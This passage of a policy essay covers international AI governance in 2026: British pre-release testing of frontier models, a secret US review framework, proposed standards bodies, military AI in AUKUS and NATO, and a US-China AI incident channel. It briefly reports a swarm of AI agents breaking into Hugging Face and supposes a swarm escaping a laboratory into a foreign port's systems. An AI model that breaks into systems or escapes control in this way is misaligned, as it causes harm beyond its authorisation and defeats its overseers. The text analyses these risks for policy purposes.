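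OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for the test. With only the public version, AISI would have learned mostly how often the model refuses, and little about what someone who stole the weights could do. AISI also had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* dates the tests to November 10 to 13, just before the model's release.

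The British government used the results immediately. The NCSC told organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to repair systems exposed to the internet within hours instead of days. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, expects models with published weights to have the same ability during 2027. The advice is public and as useful in Jakarta or Shanghai as in London. The club shared the warning but kept the model without safeguards to itself. Governments made a similar separation when they shared the idea of coded locks for nuclear weapons.

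However, AISI cannot stop a release. The Indian Express notes that it tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies. In the autumn, those agreements turned out to depend on the US government.

### Does the American framework limit foreign tests?

President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models before release. The government review lasts up to 30 days and focuses on hacking and other threats to national security, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The order states that it creates no compulsory licence. Officials finished the detailed framework in August, and the White House does not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

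Some of its contents have come out. It covers general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones now available, and it says that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, calls the result licensing in all but name, because companies had just watched the government force Anthropic to withdraw two models. That seems a fair description of the pressure on the companies, though a company that refused a review would not be breaking any known rule.

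Nobody outside the scheme knows whether the framework stops a company from sharing a model with a foreign government. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists this as one of the questions that the framework's secrecy leaves unresolved. The best evidence is how officials and companies behaved in the autumn.

ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, was the first Anthropic model that AISI did not get to test before release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director made the White House's request to withhold new models from the British. A senior official said that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

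AISI's director nevertheless told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The two statements can both be true if American officials tested the model first. By October 12 the British had regained early access.

So the framework probably contains no absolute ban on sharing with allies. If it did, officials would have had to amend it or make an exception within about three weeks, which is possible but less likely than a change in an informal policy. A requirement that American officials go first is more plausible, and it could still do harm. If a company hands over a model 30 days before release and the Americans need 10, the British have 20 left, which is plenty given that the tests on GPT-6.2 Astra took four. If the Americans take all 30, the British get the model on the same day as the public, and a British minister who wanted to complain would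 have no text to cite.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham had gone to the United Nations that September to offer AISI a leading role in AI safety and to call for a single set of global principles. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". Because Britain's access to the models depends on his government, his opposition makes it hard for Britain to offer the world a testing service.

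### Three proposals for an American-led tester

The heads of the leading companies want a more predictable arrangement. At the G7 summit in June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to shape international rules for AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international testing forum. The G7 leaders made no binding commitments, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026).

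In July Hassabis published a detailed plan for an American standards body. It is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), a private body that polices American stockbrokers and is funded by the industry and supervised by the government. The new body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test whether models can help with hacking or biological weapons, and whether they behave deceptively. AI companies would pay for it, but independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board.

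Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. TechCentral reports that this requirement would apply to every frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were public. Start-ups and universities working on weaker models would be exempt. Hassabis said in an interview published in the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* that the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger were serious enough.

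Altman's forum is similar to Hassabis's proposed body, which Altman praised. The main difference is that Altman's forum, though led by the United States, would presumably give other governments seats from the start. Amodei prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with legal power to block unsafe models. Of the three, this would be the hardest for companies to ignore or capture, but also the hardest to create, because Congress would have to pass a law. The agency could still support a shared standard even though it would belong to one government. The FAA has agreements with foreign regulators under which each side accepts much of the other's aircraft testing, and an AI agency could make similar ones.

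None of these bodies alone would have prevented the shutdown of Fable 5. TechCentral points out that the government would keep its export-control powers and could still act outside the agreed procedure. A published test might at least make such a shutdown harder to justify.

On September 15 OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) adds that the companies had not agreed on how to proceed. Two days before the announcement, the head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He objected to competitors writing safety rules, not to the rules themselves. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year, but the companies do not appear to have announced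 a launch by early December.

### How the tests could reach foreign developers

Hassabis hopes the American effort will be the starting point for international standards. His plan's one strong incentive for foreign developers to take part is access to American customers. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* expresses doubt that this is enough.

A rough calculation shows whom it would persuade. Suppose a model earns a steady profit for a time *T* before a newer one replaces it, and the review delays its release everywhere by *d*. The developer loses a fraction *d*/*T* of its worldwide profit by waiting. If it gives up the American market instead, it loses the share *s* that it would have earned there. So it submits the model if

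*s* > *d*/*T*.

With a delay of 30 days and a model that sells for a year, the threshold is about 8% of profit earned in the United States. A French company that earns a fifth of its profit there would submit its models, and a Chinese company that earns 2% there would not. If models sell for only six months, the threshold doubles. The delay would cost less if the developer could use the 30 days for work it had to do anyway.

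The French developer could lose less money, though, by releasing the model at home immediately and waiting only in the United States. It would then lose 30 days of American sales, or less than 2% of its yearly profit. People elsewhere would use the model untested for a month before Americans got a tested version. To prevent this, the standards body would have to reject models already on sale abroad, and the published accounts of Hassabis's plan don't mention such a rule.

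Under the Brussels effect, a rule in one large market spreads when companies find it easier to sell the same product everywhere. Developers generally sell one model worldwide, which favours the spread of American tests. But they can also make the model available in one country before another at almost no cost, and this ability to treat markets separately is the usual limit on the effect.

### Why Chinese developers might refuse

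Many Chinese developers publish their weights, and a company that gives its model away has few American sales to lose. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, argues that broad access makes AI safer than technological barriers do. His company's latest model is open, so Americans could keep downloading it whatever the standards body decided.

American officials could forbid cloud companies from offering such a model until it passed testing. The tester would not need the developer's help because it could download the weights, as the safety institutes did with Mistral Large and Gemma 2. But by then, nobody could recall the model. Only the developer can provide a model before release, when a bad result can still affect what is released.

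A Chinese company would take a risk by handing over an unreleased model for testing. It would be showing the model and its weaknesses to American national laboratories, some of which also design nuclear weapons. Beijing might well forbid it. Such an objection would be easy to understand, since Washington did not want even British officials to see American models first.

Passing the tests might not gain a Chinese developer much either. Hoefer told Axios that the present framework covers only cooperation before release, and that restrictions on the use of Chinese models are a separate dispute. A developer could therefore pass every test and still be shut out of the American market for other reasons. This makes access to that market a weaker incentive for safety, and chip licences have the same weakness.

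China responded to the companies' pitch at the G7 by calling for a global AI organisation open to every country, according to ITPro. The next month it founded WAICO, which it leads. This addresses the complaint about who writes the rules, but WAICO has no tests. For now, the only other option for other countries is to rely on American tests in which they have no say.

### Can a secret test be a shared standard?

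The American framework cannot be a shared standard while it remains unpublished. A developer in Seoul or Hangzhou cannot follow it because the developer has never seen the thresholds, and another government cannot tell whether a model that passed is safe enough for its own hospitals.

Evaluators have good reasons to keep part of a test secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them, and questions about biological weapons can give readers dangerous knowledge. Canada's safety institute has suggested a compromise called selective disclosure, in which evaluators would publish a test's purpose and method but withhold the dangerous details. For the American reviews, this would mean publishing the risks covered, the score at which a model fails and the test settings, but not the questions. Hassabis's plan goes partway toward this, since according to TechCentral it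 would measure models against a published protocol.

Outsiders would still have to trust whoever held the test questions. The nuclear operators in WANO accept confidential reviews partly because the reviewers come from other countries and expect a review in return. Hassabis's board would draw on industry, the American government and people who work on open-source AI. TechCentral notes that no African government would have a say in it, and the same seems to be true of European and Asian ones. Reserving some seats for the network's other institutes would be an easy improvement, and several of them have already run tests together. This would not satisfy China, which is also outside the network.

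Tom Wheeler, a former head of the American communications regulator, worries instead that a voluntary test would amount to a suggestion. He points to the Basel Committee, which writes rules for banks, and the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering. Their standards spread because ignoring them was costly. Both bodies are encouraging examples of how a club's standards can spread. A few rich countries started them, and both published their rules and later admitted China, the task force in 2007 and the committee in 2009. But banks everywhere needed to deal with American and European banks, while a Chinese AI developer can do without American customers.

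Unpredictable American policy also discourages allies, who would have to adopt the tests first. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that this unpredictability hinders even basic cooperation, such as monitoring risks and sharing information. An ally that allowed only models passed by the American body into its market would be relying on a review that Washington could change without telling it.

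## AI in military alliances: AUKUS, NATO and the declarations on responsible use

Military allies need shared AI tests more urgently than civilian regulators do, because an officer from one country may have only minutes to act on the output of another country's model.

Suppose an Australian crew uses an American model to detect submarines by sound. It detects 95% of them and raises a false alarm for 2% of other sounds, such as whales and fishing boats. Where the Americans tested it, one sound in ten came from a submarine. Out of 10,000 sounds, the model flagged 950 submarines and 180 other things, so about one alarm in six was false. In the Australian patrol area, only one sound in 200 comes from a submarine. Out of 10,000 sounds there, the model flags about 48 submarines and 199 other things, so about four alarms in five are false. An officer who knows only the American result will trust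 the model far too much.

The two navies therefore have to record the conditions of each test as well as the score. Their data formats have to match, or the model cannot read data from Australian sensors. They also need to agree on rules of use before a joint patrol sails, because one navy might let a crew fire on a single alarm while the other requires a second sensor to confirm it. The need to work with each other's equipment and information, which military planners call interoperability, gives allies a practical reason to write common standards, whatever they think about AI safety.

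### What the AUKUS countries build together

Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership in September 2021. Pillar I will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other military technology, including AI, undersea drones and hypersonic missiles. The three countries first ran jointly developed AI on their drones in April 2023, during a surveillance mission at Upavon in England, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023).

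Each AUKUS country used to train its own models on its own data and run them on its own vehicles. Kimberly Sablon, a Pentagon official quoted in GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous AI-enabled sensing systems*, said the three could now combine any of their datasets, models and vehicles. In that series of trials, an officer authorised an Australian drone to make a simulated strike only after verification.

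The Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements* reports that in October 2024, operators in the United States steered vehicles near Jervis Bay in Australia, while operators at Jervis Bay steered others off the American coast. It also reports that jointly developed software flew on an Australian patrol aircraft for the first time in July 2025. The software analysed signals from all three countries' sonobuoys, which are floating microphones used to detect submarines, and was meant to find submarines faster than human operators could alone.

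The AUKUS defence ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project" on May 30, 2026. The countries will make payloads, such as sensors and weapons, that fit one another's underwater drones, and deliveries should start in 2027. The UK Government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) promises shared standards and common control systems, and the Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes as they look ahead* (2026) mentions a common baseline for using autonomous equipment.

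Critics have called Pillar II a "solution in search of a problem", according to the United States Studies Centre's *A menu of AI and autonomy options for AUKUS Pillar II*. David Nockels, who leads the Australian side, replied in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026) that much of the work is classified. That may be a fair answer to the charge of inactivity, but it also means outsiders cannot judge the testing. The governments' public accounts describe what the systems did but do not include error rates or pass marks.

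### Trade without licences, and who may join

Since September 2024, approved organisations in the three AUKUS countries have been able to trade most military equipment, and the knowledge behind it, without American export licences. To qualify, an American company has to register with the US State Department, and an Australian or British company has to become an "Authorized User", which means accepting the department's compliance terms (*International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, 2025).

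For example, a registered company in Boston could send the design of a military sonar to an approved company in Adelaide without applying for a licence. If the Adelaide company later wanted to sell the sonar to Japan, it would need American permission, even if it had built the sonar itself from the design. In 1943 and again in 1958, Britain accepted a similar restriction on passing on nuclear information.

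By the end of 2025, more than 700 Australian and British organisations had become Authorized Users. Nockels said in mid-2026 that Australian exporters had used the scheme for more than A$460 million of sales to Britain and the United States. Some technologies remain excluded, and the State Department estimated that about 18% of licence requests for Australia and Britain would fall outside the exemption, according to PolicyRisk's *US, UK, Australia Simplify Defense Item Trade Exemptions*. In the US Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting*, the ministers promised to shorten the list of exclusions.

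The United States has been more willing to loosen export controls on uncrewed vehicles than on the software that steers them. In September 2026, it eased controls on underwater drones weighing up to 8,000 pounds, except those specially designed to do more than follow a set route, hold position and avoid collisions. The State Department also plans to review its controls on autonomy itself, according to Mondaq's *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR* (2026).

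Since at least 2024, the partners have argued over whether to admit other countries. That April, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, ruled out new members but was open to Japan joining individual projects, according to Breaking Defense's *As AUKUS opens discussions with Japan, officials confident Pillar I will continue* (2024). A diplomatic source told the Taipei Times (2024) that Australia feared a fourth member would complicate the submarine programme. The Washington Times (2024) reported that in September the three governments said they were also consulting Canada, New Zealand and South Korea.

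Asia Society's *Expand AUKUS Pillar Two* argues that careful sharing with all four countries would strengthen deterrence and American industry. Some analysts quoted by DefenseScoop worried that China would see a larger AUKUS as an escalation. So far Albanese's approach has prevailed. In 2025 Japan joined an exercise that used sound to send tasks to an underwater drone, but AUKUS still has three members.

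The trade exemption is just as closed to other countries. In December 2025, the State Department declined to extend it to Canada, which has a separate exemption, or to let AUKUS partners pass equipment on freely to NATO and Five Eyes countries. It said Congress had written the law only for Australia and Britain. Other allies may get an easier route. ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews* describes a planned general licence for certain shipments to a "select group" of trusted governments. Neither scheme gives better terms to countries that test their military AI more carefully.

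### NATO's principles and the search for a test

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability means that people can notice when a system behaves in unintended ways and switch it off.

A principle like reliability can be tested only once someone specifies a number and a set of conditions. NATO might require, for example, that no more than half of the submarine detector's alarms be false in the waters where a crew will use it. The detector would meet that limit in the American test but not on the Australian patrol.

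NATO gave this job to a Data and AI Review Board, which began work on a certification standard in February 2023 and hoped to finish that year. A revised strategy in July 2024 called for an alliance-wide network of testing facilities. But no public NATO document appears to require a certificate before forces use an AI system. Part of the difficulty is that NATO itself owns few weapons. Its members buy their own, and a NATO standardisation agreement binds only the members that accept it.

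NATO has moved faster in buying the technology. In 2025, it acquired a version of Maven Smart System, an American AI system for analysing battlefield data, about six months after setting out what it needed. American forces used Maven to help identify targets in Iran in early 2026, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

### Security advice that anyone can use

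The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) have publicly released advice on protecting AI systems. In November 2023, British and American agencies led work on the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. Besides the Five Eyes, these countries included France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Singapore, Chile and Nigeria, but not China. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation, and advise developers, among other things, to anticipate attacks, protect model weights and prepare for incidents.

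Only the Five Eyes agencies signed a second guide, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, in April 2024. It is for organisations that run models somebody else has built. It recommends checking digital signatures before installing a model, to make sure nobody has altered the files.

Publishing the advice has a drawback for intelligence agencies, since a Chinese laboratory that followed it would be harder to spy on. But the agencies also want thousands of companies at home to follow the advice, and they could not reach those companies if it were secret.

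The guidelines have also spread beyond the governments that endorsed them. Britain based a voluntary code of practice on them in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification that April. ETSI's members include the Chinese company Huawei, so Chinese engineers can now help revise a text that began with two Western security agencies. But the text covers protecting AI from attackers and doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be.

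### The declarations on responsible use

Outside these alliances, governments have mostly dealt with military AI through voluntary declarations. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in February 2023. The United States launched its own declaration at the first summit, in The Hague.

| Text | Date | Endorsing states | United States | China |
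|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| US-led Political Declaration | Launched February 2023 | 47 by November 2023 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

The American text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, calls for states to keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command, test it for well-defined uses and be able to switch it off. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reports that 47 states joined. The South China Morning Post's *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China* reports that most of the main American allies joined but China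 was "notably absent".

China endorsed the general appeal in The Hague but not the more detailed one in Seoul. Just Security reports that China objected mainly to wording about human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The United States joined China in declining to endorse the A Coruña summit's declaration. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that 85 states attended and that this was the first REAIM document that neither power supported. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that, according to delegates, tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. The Chinese newspaper Beijing Daily, quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, attributed the American refusal to fear of losing a technological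 lead, but offered less explanation for China's own refusal.

Endorsements of the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) did not follow bloc lines. Kenya, Pakistan, Senegal and Georgia endorsed it and later signed the agreement to found China's WAICO. NATO has its own AI principles, but its members did not all support this wider text. Only 24 of the 32 are on the list of endorsing states, and the United States, Poland and the three Baltic states are among those missing.

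### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States has changed its position more than China has since 2024. That year it voted for a UN resolution on military AI, which a General Assembly committee approved 165 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. In 2025 it opposed the next resolution, which the Assembly adopted 167 to 5. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the other opponents as Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

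In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States said that it would reject any UN effort to assert control over AI but welcomed discussion outside the UN. REAIM was outside the UN, yet the United States declined to endorse its document a few months later. In June 2026 it also stayed away from a three-day UN meeting in Geneva that the 2025 resolution had set up. Klare reports that Russia's delegate there firmly opposed any binding measures. Trump and Xi reached their November agreement on human involvement in military decisions outside all these forums.

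Governments divide differently over nuclear weapons. Another resolution in 2025, which demanded human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, passed by 118 votes to 9, with the United States, Russia, Britain and France against. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained. Britain and France could endorse the A Coruña document two months later partly because it contains no such demand. An expert commission had recommended a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, but the summit left this out of the document.

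### Requirements and promises

The REAIM (2026) outcome document "invites" governments to test their systems, tie each one to the uses it was tested for, and keep records, including incident reports. It covers more of the six parts of a safety standard than anything AUKUS has published. But certification applies only "where appropriate", and nobody checks whether endorsing states have done any of this.

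AUKUS has firmer obligations on narrower subjects. A company that breaks the terms of the trade exemption can lose access to American technology. The rule that payloads must be interchangeable needs almost no enforcement, because Australia cannot use a British sensor that does not fit its drones. However, a sensor can fit and still raise too many false alarms. Joint operations reveal an incompatible data format on the first day, but they may not reveal an unreliable model until it makes a serious mistake. The need for interoperability therefore gives allies a stronger reason to agree on common formats than on common limits on error.

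It also makes AI quicker to deploy. Nockels said Pillar II aims to get equipment to the armed forces as quickly as possible. Trust in the safeguards may also encourage wider use, as with coded locks for nuclear weapons. If better testing halves a model's rate of false alarms, but commanders then use it three times as often, total false alarms rise by half.

Supporters of alliance standards can reply that armed forces will adopt AI anyway, and that others can copy a tested rule more easily than a vague one. An instruction to "promote robust testing" gives a navy little guidance, but the Indian or Chinese navy could add to its training manual a rule that no crew may rely on a detector until the detector has passed a stated test in similar waters. The spread of the Five Eyes guidance supports this argument, since other bodies could build on a detailed public text.

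AUKUS can't have that effect while its tests are secret, but the three governments could adopt the selective disclosure that Canada's safety institute has suggested and withhold only the scores and sensor data.

Rival navies have reason to want some common rules because their vessels meet at sea. In 2014, more than twenty navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted a voluntary code of signals and manoeuvres for unplanned encounters. The code was written for crews that could talk to each other by radio. An AUKUS drone that misreads a Chinese vessel's turn as an attack could start a fight that neither side wants. Rules for how drones behave in such encounters are therefore probably the part of the alliance's work most worth sharing with China.

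## The United States and China talk about AI safety

American and Chinese officials have had little chance to discuss AI safety, including rules for drones. They held one official meeting on the subject in May 2024 and then none for more than two years, which Xiao (2026) calls remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. In 2026 Trump and Xi met three times, and their governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Journalists have reported further agreements, but mostly from officials' remarks.

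### From Geneva to Beijing

According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American delegation came to the 2024 meeting in Geneva to discuss safety and critical technologies, while China saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks. A government with that aim can consider a meeting successful even without an agreement.

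In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider agreement that also keeps AI out of nuclear command systems. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) mentions only the human decision. The narrower version would let a general choose from a list of options produced by an AI model, which the wider one would rule out. The narrower version fits better with later American policy, since the United States voted in 2025 against a UN resolution on human control of nuclear command systems that use AI.

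The two governments held no second round of official talks after Trump returned to office in 2025. The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Four days after the visit ended, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson confirmed that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) that Xi would visit Washington in the fall, which gave officials a date to work toward.

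Bessent was more specific. According to Fudan University, he told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The protocol would target terrorists and criminals, who threaten both governments, so it need not limit what either government does itself. It would still be harder on China, because many leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and nobody can keep a published model away from terrorists.

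### The September agreement

Expectations for the first talks were low. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), thought officials would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. On September 20 Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

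Within a week both governments had announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. Their texts are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) refers to "AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), refers to "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", as quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). The Chinese ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*) but did not adopt the term.

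For now the difference is harmless, since Trump uses his term in place of "AI". But an American official who understood the term as researchers do, to mean AI far beyond human ability, could argue that no reportable incident had ever happened.

On September 26, President Trump said that the United States was so far ahead in AI that it would not share its advances with China, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. He added that the two leaders had spent little time discussing AI, and most of that time on the new name.

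### The November meeting in Shenzhen

The presidents met again on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The table separates what the governments announced at each 2026 meeting from what officials and reporters said about it.

| Meeting | Government announcements | Remarks and press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | China: the governments will hold a dialogue on AI | Trump: possible work on "guardrails". Bessent: a protocol to keep models from non-state actors |
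| Washington, September | Both: a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | Bessent: notification of incidents that threaten national security |
| Shenzhen, November | China: more cooperation on AI, which should stay under human control | Trump: both leaders want moderate regulation. Bessent: humans involved in military decisions. Press: "minimum guardrails" |

Global Times (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks. Both sides pledged more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese readout cited in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared the next day.

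The September texts included a promise of another exchange on AI in November, which The Korea Times took to mean the presidents' own meeting. That meeting lasted an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). If The Korea Times was right, the presidents had to fit AI safety into that hour along with trade, Iran and Taiwan.

The phrase "minimum guardrails" is weak evidence of an agreement. It comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and neither Global Times nor CNA uses it, though both quote the Chinese readout. It may be a summary of Trump's remark to Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations and would work together on them.

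The military agreement has a better source, but only on the American side. Bessent described it to CNBC without making clear whether it covers every military decision or only major actions. A rule covering every decision would forbid a warship's defense system from shooting down incoming missiles without an order, while a rule covering only major actions would probably allow it. Xi's published remark about keeping AI under human control does not mention armed forces and is compatible with either version. Neither navy can tell its crews what has changed until the governments publish a text.

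### What an incident channel needs

In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. If a similar swarm escaped from an American laboratory and got into a Chinese port's computers, engineers there would see an attack coming from American machines. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that governments that distrust each other could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation. A quick message from Washington might prevent that, but only if the two sides had agreed in advance on how to send it and what it should contain.

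To set up incident reporting, the United States and China would need to define an incident. Bucknall and colleagues note that a reporting rule must specify the type and size of the incidents it covers, and who should receive which information. Bessent has suggested that future talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, but these topics don't set a minimum severity. Experts from both countries have done some of the groundwork unofficially. At one meeting, they compared ways of sorting AI risks into tiers and discussed what "loss of control" means, according to the Tsinghua center's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*.

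Each government also needs a contact point, an office with someone on duty who knows whom to call. Bessent has led the talks for the United States, but the Treasury does not normally handle attacks on ports. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the Chinese government sees infighting in Washington over a scandal about Nvidia chips and doesn't know "who they can talk to".

A reporting deadline matters more for AI incidents than for nuclear accidents, because a swarm of AI agents could do its damage within hours. The 1986 nuclear convention only requires governments to report "promptly". An American AI developer would also have to tell the US government before it could warn China. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government quickly of serious bypasses of its safeguards, but a warning channel between the two countries would need similar promises from every frontier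 developer in both.

Protecting secrets is the hardest part. Washington could tell the port's engineers that the attack was an accident and explain which machines it came from and how to block them, without revealing anything about the model's weights or training. But the engineers would also want to know which software flaws the agents had used. If Washington told them, Chinese hackers could exploit the same flaws against anyone who had not yet fixed them. Chinese officials might also suspect that Washington was blaming a runaway model for a deliberate attack, and the records that could reassure them would reveal even more.

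VietNamNet reports that neither government has explained what counts as an incident, how the channel will work or which agencies will use it. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) adds that the White House gave no starting date and that nobody has said what information the two sides will exchange. The governments may have settled some of this privately. The American and Chinese militaries are also working on a memorandum about crisis communication, which they agreed in September to conclude as soon as possible.

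### Disputes before every summit

Each of the three summits in 2026 followed an American move against Chinese AI. Before the Beijing summit, the White House science office accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of using distillation to copy American models. On September 8, the FBI and two other agencies repeated the accusation and named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The rule on rented chips came out three days before the Shenzhen summit, and the ministry again threatened countermeasures.

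The talks continued partly because officials kept chips out of them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent's September proposal did not address export controls. In Shenzhen, neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese readout mentioned chips. Trump had also postponed tougher limits, telling reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there".

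Keeping chips off the agenda prevents a dispute over them from ending the safety talks, but it also means American negotiators cannot offer chips in return for safety tests, which is the bargain in *Chips for Peace*.

The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi wanted the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent had said in May that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". So the United States also hopes to set AI practices abroad, but without negotiating them.

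### Which safety work rivals can share

Researchers in the two countries cooperate more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. Their study asks which kinds of technical work rival governments could safely share, and it compares four:

- **Verification:** ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much compute a developer used to train it.
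- **Protocols:** written procedures, including rules for reporting incidents.
- **Infrastructure:** shared software or computers for safety research.
- **Evaluations:** methods of testing what a model can do.

They rated each area by whether cooperation could make AI more powerful in general, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give the partner a chance to do harm.

| Area | More powerful AI | Helps the rival | Exposes secrets | Opportunity for harm |
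|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification are better suited to cooperation between rivals than evaluations and infrastructure. They do not rank the areas further, but protocols are the safest by their ratings.

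Evaluations carry more risk because testers have to draw out a model's best performance. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improves its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A tester who shows a rival such a technique also helps the rival get better results from its own model.

Verification has different problems. Inspectors who count the chips in a data centre may also learn how its owners guard it. If two governments design a monitoring device together, one could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the design and paying people who find flaws.

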